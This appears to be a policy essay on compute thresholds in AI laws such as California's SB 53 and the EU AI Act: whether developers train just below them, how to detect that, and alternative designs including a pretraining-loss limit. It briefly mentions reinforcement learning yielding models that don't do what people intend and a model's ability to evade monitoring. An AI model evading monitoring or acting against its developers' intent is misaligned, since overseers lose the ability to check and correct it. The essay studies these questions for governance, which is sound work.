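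Distillation helps a small model keep much of a larger one's ability. DistilBERT, an early example cited by Epoch AI, kept 97 percent of the original model's capabilities with 40 percent fewer parameters and 3 percent of the training compute. More recently, Meta distilled its small and medium-sized Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth. A company can thus sell models trained with modest amounts of compute while training a much larger model to distill them from. If that is common, the number of released models above 10^26 operations understates the number of training runs of that size.

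A shortage of chips is a less convincing explanation for Anthropic. A training run of 10^26 operations would use a small part of the computing Anthropic pays for, although the company has to divide its chips among customers, experiments and several training projects. A shortage is a better explanation for smaller companies and for Chinese developers who face export controls.

There is strong evidence that training has shifted towards reinforcement learning. According to Epoch AI, pre-training made up 90 to 99 percent of training compute when EU officials drafted the AI Act. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that *pretraining loss*, a model's error in predicting text after pre-training, does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Two models with the same loss can therefore have very different abilities.

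Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that GPT-4o and o3, OpenAI's later reasoning model, had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a combined measure of capability. Radar Digital lists similar results for three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, which scored 130, 133 and 140 with nearly identical losses. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. These scores come from Anthropic's own index, and the company did not test every model under the same conditions, so small differences may mean little, though the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 is harder to dismiss.

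Suppose o3 started from a model the size of GPT-4o, and OpenAI then spent as much compute on reinforcement learning as on everything before it. The total would be

2 × (3.8 × 10^25) = 7.6 × 10^25

which is still below California's threshold. A developer gains no legal advantage from the switch itself, because both California and the EU count reinforcement learning. It simply gets more capability from each operation.

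This kind of training could also push models over the threshold. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the compute used for reasoning training, a form of reinforcement learning, was growing about tenfold every three to five months. Another tenfold increase would take the hypothetical o3 to about 4 × 10^26. McCandlish's figure includes reinforcement learning, so Anthropic must have increased its compute for that training more slowly than Epoch's estimated rate, or started from a much smaller amount.

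The best explanation for Anthropic's disclosure is that better algorithms and reinforcement learning raised capability, while the cost of serving users gave the company a reason to keep its models small. The evidence for the role of serving costs is indirect, because Anthropic hasn't published the sizes of its models. It is also of little use for judging other companies. McCandlish believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, but he has no access to their compute totals.

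### How a bunching test would work

A researcher could use a bunching test to look for avoidance without asking developers about their motives. The researcher would list every large model by its total training compute, then compare the number of models just below 10^26 operations with the number expected if that threshold had no legal importance.

Kumar and Manning's pattern of equal numbers in each tenfold band gives a rough estimate of how many models to expect just below 10^26. The range from 8 × 10^25 to 10^26 covers about a tenth of the band from 10^25 to 10^26 on a logarithmic scale. That band held about 28 models in April 2025, so an even spread would put two or three in the narrow range. Chance alone often produces five, so a researcher would need to find about seven before the surplus looked statistically significant. The median forecasts imply about 84 models in the band and eight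 in the narrow range by the end of 2028, when a researcher would need to find 14.

Those calculations assume that the researcher knows each total exactly. Outsiders have to infer totals from clues such as prices, response speed and the developer's chips, and the uncertainty is often wider than the range they want to examine. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the backslashN thread, had estimated that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations. After McCandlish's statement, he revised his assumptions to 450 billion *active* parameters, meaning those that take part in processing each token, and 60 training tokens for each of them, or 27 trillion in all. With the usual formula, that gives

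6 × (4.5 × 10^11) × (2.7 × 10^13) ≈ 7.3 × 10^25

His estimate fell to about a quarter of its earlier value, from above the legal threshold to below it, although nothing about the models had changed. Errors of that size would spread a real cluster of models over a wide range. If estimates could be off by a factor of two either way, a model trained with 9.9 × 10^25 operations could be estimated at anywhere from about 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26.

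Tuttle's method for drug weights doesn't solve the problem. It compares the same range before and after a number becomes legally important, but there was no earlier distribution around 10^26 to compare with the present one. President Biden's executive order introduced the 10^26 threshold in October 2023, and even Gemini Ultra, the largest model of that year in Epoch AI's data, used only half that much compute.

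California's heavier duties and its civil penalty apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. If developers are limiting compute to avoid these rules, bunching just below the threshold should be more common among those companies than among smaller ones. But smaller companies also have less money for computing, and few train models anywhere near 10^26.

Regulators could detect bunching below a threshold better than outside researchers if they collected precise compute totals. The European Commission receives totals for models above 10^25, so over time it could check for bunching at the American threshold. It could not do the same at its own threshold, because models just below it go unreported. Even a provider's own estimate may be off by 30 percent, which would blur a cluster just below either threshold.

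### Gamed or overtaken?

A developer has gamed a threshold if it would have trained a larger model without the law. If it would have trained the same model anyway, and that model is as dangerous as those the law was meant to cover, then progress has made the threshold outdated. The law's duties don't apply to the model in either case, but gaming mainly affects models whose planned training compute was slightly above the threshold, while an outdated threshold can miss a whole generation of models.

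Nvidia's motive for the A800 was fairly clear, because it cut the connection speed of an existing chip within weeks of a new export rule. The evidence on training compute includes no comparable episode. McCandlish attributed Anthropic's totals to its methods, and Kumar and Manning raised the possibility of avoidance but named no developer that had practised it. Nesov mentions a large pre-training run that Anthropic has put off until January 2027, but describes the delay as a voluntary step to slow the pace of AI, unconnected with any legal threshold.

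The case that the threshold has been overtaken is much stronger. Even if algorithms only doubled in efficiency each year, the slowest rate in Epoch AI's range, a capability that took 10^26 operations in October 2023 would have taken about an eighth as many three years later. California's legislators expected something like this, acknowledging in SB 53's findings, which AGORA reproduces, that models from smaller companies or models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and require new legislation. They did not mention that a large company could advance the frontier with models below the threshold, which happened in the law's first year.

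Companies can also benefit from an outdated threshold without changing their models, by persuading legislators to leave it alone. Such lobbying games the rule instead of the measured quantity, so it would leave no bunching of models just below the threshold. To address opponents' concerns, legislators removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers SB 53 covers, which made the law harder to keep up to date. At least in public, though, Anthropic has recently asked for a lower threshold and OpenAI for a stronger law.

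A change in the threshold would help to separate the two explanations. If developers were keeping models just below 10^26 for legal reasons, the cluster should disappear once California, New York and Illinois all stopped using that number, as bunching did in Pakistan after the tax reform. Developers who chose their training runs for other reasons would have no need to change them.

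## Which designs would reduce avoidance, and at what cost?

A fixed threshold is easy to understand and easy to stay just below. Most proposals that make avoidance harder also make the rule harder to understand, predict or enforce.

### Gradual consequences or clear rules?

The legal scholar Adam Kolber makes the general case against cliffs in *The Bumpiness of Criminal Law* (2016), which restates a distinction from his article *Smooth and Bumpy Laws* (2014). A law is *smooth* if a gradual change in the facts causes a gradual change in the consequence, and *bumpy* if a small change in the facts can cause an abrupt one. Kolber accepts that the law must draw lines, but not that crossing one must have a dramatic effect. For example, a court could give someone who has barely broken the law a correspondingly light sentence.

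His argument rests on leading theories of punishment, which tie it to things like culpability or dangerousness that come in degrees. In *Discontinuities in Criminal Law*, Eisenberg also observes that proportionality seems to call for smooth laws, although real criminal law is full of jumps. The danger of an AI model also comes in degrees.

Kolber (2020) points out in *Line Drawing in the Dark* that smoothing also reduces the damage from drawing a line in the wrong place. Smoothing reduces the damage from measurement errors too. The European Commission accepts compute estimates that are off by as much as 30 percent. An error of that size can decide whether a provider has the extra duties at a cliff, but it would change those duties only slightly if they grew gradually.

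A single number has advantages. A developer can look up the 10^26 threshold before it spends any money. Two developers with the same compute total have the same duties, whereas how a third-strike defendant was treated in California depended heavily on the county's prosecutors and judges. An official can also check a total without deciding how dangerous a model is.

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes rules from standards mainly by when they get their content. Lawmakers decide what a rule, such as a speed limit, requires before people act. Courts decide what a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, requires when they judge what somebody did. Rules take more work to write, but they are easier for people to follow and for courts to apply. However, a rule covers some harmless conduct and misses some harmful conduct.

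On this reasoning, a rule is most worthwhile when it will apply to the same kind of conduct many times. By April 2025, about 30 models had been trained with more than 10^25 operations, few enough for officials to examine each one. But thousands of developers train smaller models and need a cheap way to establish that the law doesn't apply to them. A compute threshold works well for those developers, even if it is a poor way to decide what the largest ones should do.

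### Duties that grow by tiers

A legislature can make a law's cut-offs less abrupt and still write it as a rule. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow 2012) treats how detailed a law is as a separate question from when its content is decided. California and the EU each already have two tiers of duties.

The earlier notch model shows how adding tiers would affect avoidance. Suppose compliance costs 20 percent of the price of a training run at the threshold *T*, or about $44 million if *T* is 10^26 operations. Developers who had wanted to use up to 1.70 times *T* would stop at *T*. Now suppose the legislature splits the duties into five equal parts costing $8.8 million each, and starts a new part each time compute doubles.

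| Line | Cost of the new duties, as a share of a run at that line | Developers stop there if they wanted up to |
|---|---|---|
| *T* | 4% | 1.30 *T* |
| 2*T* | 2% | 2.41 *T* |
| 4*T* | 1% | 4.58 *T* |
| 8*T* | 0.5% | 8.81 *T* |
| 16*T* | 0.25% | 17.1 *T* |

Splitting the duties equally across five thresholds reduces the largest cut that any developer would make from 41 percent of its planned compute to 23 percent. But about 40 percent more developers would stop just below a threshold than under the single-threshold design, if planned runs are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. Their cuts would be smaller, so they would give up about half as much compute in total, measured in doublings. Each would also escape only a fifth of the duties.

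The drawback of this design is weaker coverage of models between *T* and 16*T*. A developer that trains a model with three times *T* has every duty under the single threshold, but only two-fifths of them under the tiers. No developer has them all until 16*T*, or 1.6 × 10^27 operations, more than three times the estimate for Grok 4.

If the legislature instead put the top tier at 10^26 operations and started the others lower, the lowest threshold would be about 6 × 10^24. A run of that size costs only about $14 million, so the first $8.8 million of duties would be a large added expense. A developer that had wanted to use twice as much compute would stop at that threshold.

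Some duties are also hard to impose in part. Fees and the amount of outside testing can rise with compute, but a company can't sensibly protect only some of its whistleblowers. Tiers work best for duties whose cost rises with how thoroughly a developer carries them out.

### A presumption with exceptions in both directions

The EU AI Act's compute threshold creates only a rebuttable presumption, so the developer of a large but mediocre model can contest its classification instead of shrinking it. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, which makes stopping at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP a less reliable way to avoid the stricter rules.

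The more likely officials are to designate a model that stops at the line, the less reliably stopping there avoids the duties. Suppose the duties cost 20 percent of a threshold run and a developer expects officials to designate its model four times out of five. Stopping at the line would then save only a fifth of the duties' cost on average, so the developer would stop there only if it had wanted to use up to 1.30 times *T*. This matches the improvement the five tiers achieve at the first line, without adding new lines.

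However, four in five would be hard to reach. Providers below the threshold don't have to send the Commission their compute totals, so officials must learn about a model in some other way and then show that its capabilities justify designation. If officials rarely designate models this way, the power to do so will hardly change developers' plans.

Designation also brings back the problem of unequal treatment. Two providers with similar models may get different decisions, and neither can be sure of its duties when it starts training. The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) proposes safeguards for a similar kind of official discretion. An agency that can restrict dangerous models would have to hold equally capable models to the same standards, and developers could challenge its decisions through a fast court procedure. Such safeguards protect developers from arbitrary decisions, but they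 also give well-funded companies more ways to delay.

### Capability tests as a second trigger

A law can also apply heavier duties to any model that does well enough on tests of dangerous abilities, whatever its training compute. This would cover models that became capable through better algorithms, distillation or extra computation when they are used. The EU's class is already formally based on capabilities, with compute as a shortcut. Anthropic notes that the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall over time, and that a capability threshold may then make sense.

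Adding a capability test to a compute threshold reduces avoidance only if meeting either one is enough to bring a model under the law. The first American chip rule applied only to chips that exceeded both of two limits, so Nvidia escaped it by lowering the connection speed alone. Heim and Koessler would consider adding the number of users as well as capability, so that the law also covers the most widely used models.

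Tests come late, though, and most developers shouldn't have to run expensive evaluations just to learn that they are exempt. A two-stage law would deal with this by requiring only notification and testing above a fairly low compute line, and basing any further duties on the test results. Crossing the line would then add no more than the cost of the tests, so developers would gain little by staying below it.

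If capability tests replaced compute thresholds, developers would be tempted to game the tests instead, because a pass mark is also a threshold. A developer that wants a low score can try less hard to bring out a model's abilities, or choose a lenient evaluator. Anthropic calls the second tactic "evaluator shopping" and proposes that agencies rate evaluators and, in high-stakes cases, assign good ones to developers at random.

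Lawmakers have found this part easier to propose than to design. In October 2026 *Politico* published a leaked draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, the draft lets evaluators certify themselves, without standards or licences. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that OpenAI's own proposals develop the plan to override state laws far more fully than the measurement methods, the definitions of thresholds or the institutions that would assess models.

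### Duties on the company

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that the law should regulate the large companies that develop the most powerful AI, rather than individual models. The trigger could be a company's spending on AI research and development. A company that can easily cut 10 percent off a training run still can't shrink its whole research programme to escape a $10 million compliance bill.

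SB 53 moves partly in this direction by defining large frontier developers, but a company can still keep its next model out of the published framework by training it with less than 10^26 operations. Anthropic's proposal would close much of that gap. A covered developer would have to publish a risk report at least every six months on all the models it offers to outside users and any substantially riskier ones it uses internally, so it could not remove a model from the report by making it slightly smaller.

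This design also handles distillation better. A company that trains a huge model, keeps it in-house and sells small copies would have to consider the large model and the copies in the same report if the large one is substantially riskier.

The avoidance would move to the company's accounts. French employers kept their headcount at 49, or at least reported that they did. An AI company on course for $501 million in revenue could postpone a $2 million contract until January and stay below California's revenue threshold for another year, because the law uses the previous calendar year's figure. If the law counted research spending, the company could describe some of its engineers' work as customer support.

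A more serious weakness is that a small company can build something dangerous. A law based only on company size does not cover a start-up that trains a very capable model cheaply, so it lets fewer rich companies avoid regulation but leaves more poor ones unregulated.

### Related runs and forbidden motives

Laws on training compute can add related runs together, just as banks must combine a customer's cash transactions in a day and the newest chip rule combines data centers that share work. The EU and California already count fine-tuning by the original developer, so splitting one long training run into several shorter ones doesn't keep the developer under the threshold. A stricter law could also count the compute used to train a teacher model toward the total of every student model that learns from it.

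Suppose a company trains a teacher model with 3 × 10^26 operations and a student model with 6 × 10^25. Counting the teacher in full gives the student a total of 3.6 × 10^26, well above California's threshold. But if the company trains ten such students, counting the teacher in full for each one overstates the compute used to train them. Dividing the teacher's compute equally among them gives each student a total of 9 × 10^25, which is below the threshold, and lets the company lower every total by training more students. There is no obviously right answer, and models increasingly learn from other models, including ones that belong to someone else.

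Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the compute used in the large pre-training run, partly because developers fine-tune the same model repeatedly and partly because fine-tuning usually added only about 1 percent to the total. The largest addition they knew of for such models was about 14 percent. Their advice was reasonable in 2024, but reinforcement learning now accounts for much of AI progress, and a law that left it out would give developers a strong reason to do more of it.

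Legislators could also forbid avoidance, as Congress did when it criminalized splitting cash deposits to prevent a report. An AI law might bar developers from limiting a training run mainly to escape a duty. This would catch a company that stops at 9.9 × 10^25 operations and states in an email that it did so to escape the duty.

The rule would catch few others. A developer may want a smaller model because it is cheaper to run or because better methods made a larger one unnecessary. Such reasons would be easy to give and hard to disprove. The rule might also push companies into training larger models than they need, to avoid suspicion. Splitting a deposit to avoid reporting, which structuring law prohibits, leaves the customer's total cash unchanged, but a smaller training run produces a different model.

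A milder rule would require developers slightly below the threshold to report their totals and show how they calculated them, so officials would learn who was near it. The new reporting line would cause little avoidance of its own. If it were set at 8 × 10^25 and reporting cost $100,000 per run, the notch model implies that developers would stop there only if they had wanted up to about 3 percent more compute.

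### Regular updating

When a threshold is outdated, developers can escape regulation without any effort. The European Commission can usually change its threshold itself, but only the Legislature can change California's. Under Anthropic's framework, an agency would review who is covered at least once a year.

It isn't obvious whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, since they reduce the compute needed to train a dangerous model. But Heim and Koessler also list reasons to raise it. Officials may learn that models of a certain size are fairly harmless, and as computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more developers with little money. Society may also become better at withstanding attacks that involve AI.

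An automatic formula for lowering the threshold would prevent lobbying over each change, but nobody knows the right formula. If the law lowered the threshold from 10^26 operations in proportion to gains in algorithmic efficiency, it would reach 2.5 × 10^25 after two years at the low end of Epoch AI's range, where efficiency doubles each year. It would reach 10^24 at Epoch's best guess and 4 × 10^22 at the high end. A threshold of 4 × 10^22 would cover models that many universities could train.

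Legislators could instead set the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning forecast that such a threshold would cover a fairly steady 14 to 16 new models a year until 2028. But a developer's duties would depend on what its competitors had trained, so one very large run elsewhere could exempt several capable models from the rules.

Speed matters because developers can plan around a slow process. The leaked federal draft appears to make the process slower. Hashim calls it "remarkably rigid" because the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. The draft would also override frontier AI laws like those in California, New York and Illinois, so stricter rules would require new legislation in Congress. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the company would revise the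 part on state laws.

Flexible thresholds also have drawbacks. A developer planning a training run a year ahead wants to know which rules will apply when the run ends, and a company that expects the threshold to drop may rush to release its model first.

### The dispute over 10^25

Anthropic has proposed moving the line to cover models above 10^25 operations. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, objected in October that the draft bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he also argued on 30 November that rules meant for the most advanced AI would burden small firms and independent developers, while rich laboratories could easily absorb the cost.

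The framework exempts small developers. It covers a company only if the company develops models that take more than 10^25 operations and also either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A start-up with a model of 3 × 10^25 operations, $50 million in revenue and $200 million in research spending would have no duties. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists four companies above the thresholds (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI) and perhaps Meta as a fifth.

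The research-spending test also covers a laboratory that has several billion dollars from investors but nothing to sell. The heavier duties in California's SB 53 don't apply to such a laboratory, however large its models are, because it has no revenue.

Sacks's objection is therefore weak as a description of the framework today, but stronger as a prediction. The $500 million line rises with inflation, not with industry growth. A training run of 10^25 operations costs about $22 million at current rental prices, which many established software companies could afford. As their income from AI grows, more of them will pass both lines. Sacks was also attacking the draft bill, which Cimino described as "a translation of those ideas into legislative language" in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If a bill applied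 the 10^25 threshold without the conditions on size, his objection would be a good one.

His comparison of 10^25 with today's leading models is weaker. According to EconoTimes, those models took about 10^27 operations to train, a hundred times the proposed threshold. The largest known run took about half that. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26, so for at least one leading company the gap is usually less than tenfold.

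Lowering the line also strengthens the incentive to avoid it, because the same duties are ten times as large a burden relative to a run that costs a tenth as much. Without an exemption by size, a lower line would therefore cause more avoidance among the companies Sacks has in mind. With the exemption, few of the companies covered would plan runs that small, and those near the size cut-off would have more reason to watch their revenue than their compute.

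### Is compute still worth counting?

Moving the threshold helps only if compute indicates something about danger, which Hooker doubted in 2024. Heim and Koessler replied that her paper raised relevant problems but lacked nuance about what a threshold is for. They thought a threshold only had to serve as a first filter, and they judged compute considerably better suited to that role than the other proposed metrics, including risk estimates and capability tests.

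Events since then have supported Hooker's argument about the fixed number. Some of the most advanced models of 2026 fall below 10^26, and models that began with similar pre-training differ greatly in ability. Heim and Koessler had suggested that the link between compute and risk might weaken gradually rather than abruptly. Cotra and colleagues found a recent acceleration in OpenAI's models, which makes a gradual change look less likely.

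A compute threshold can still be the right kind of filter even if its number is wrong. The Claude models that advanced the frontier probably lie mostly above 10^25 operations, if McCandlish is right that Anthropic's proposal would cover more of them. Heim and Koessler always expected regulators to update the number and add other measures as the link between compute and capability weakened. Hooker's side can reply that a threshold contributes little if it needs frequent updates and a capability test to catch what it misses. That seems too harsh when the threshold only decides whom to examine, but it is a fair criticism of SB 53, which attaches nearly all its duties to the number and gives officials no power to examine models below it.

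### A limit on loss instead

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories agree on common limits based partly on pretraining loss. They would promise not to cross each limit until they had become better at understanding and monitoring their models. Unlike compute, loss reflects improvements in algorithms, because it measures what training has achieved.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published a reply on 4 December. He welcomed the data but saw three drawbacks, according to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. One is that loss doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Another is that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that don't do what people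 intend. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

The remaining drawback is gaming. By changing how it trains a model, a company could make the loss look worse without making the model weaker, at almost no cost. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example. *Perplexity* is another way of expressing loss:

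loss = average of −ln(probability that the model gave to the correct next token)

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. A model could be extremely capable and still have infinite perplexity if it can never write the letter Z, because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero.

A less obvious trick, invented here for illustration, would be to add a meaningless token to the model's vocabulary and always give it a tenth of the probability. Every real token then has nine-tenths of its former probability, and the loss rises by

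−ln(0.9) ≈ 0.105

The company could ignore the extra token when customers use the model, so the model would work exactly as before. According to Cotra and colleagues, the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models has recently been falling by about 0.156 a year. If that figure is a natural logarithm per token, the trick would hide about eight months of progress.

An auditor would find that particular token quickly. But Larsen and colleagues expect subtler versions, and in some cases it would be unclear whether a company was gaming. The company might have a good technical reason to divide text into tokens differently, or to train a model to predict several tokens at once. Larsen and colleagues propose that competent outsiders read the training algorithms and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out abilities that its developer had hidden.

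A compute threshold compares rather well with the loss limit in Pachocki's proposal. A developer that really uses fewer operations usually gets a weaker model, while one that worsens its measured loss may give up nothing. Developers would also have a much stronger incentive to avoid the loss limit, because reaching it would require them to hold back their next model, while crossing a compute threshold requires them to comply with some duties.

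A limit can also store up progress for later. Lorica notes Anthropic's concern that laboratories would use the wait to find better ways to train models. Larsen and colleagues call the result an overhang, and warn that a company could advance very quickly once the limit was relaxed or the company broke its promise.

They still favour the limit, if a reasonable third party judges compliance. It leaves companies less room for gaming than a promise to write a convincing safety argument, and they expect outsiders would notice blatant gaming and improve the standard. Kaplan would track other things alongside loss, including a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. A company would find it harder to distort all of these at once, but laboratories would first have to agree how to measure them.
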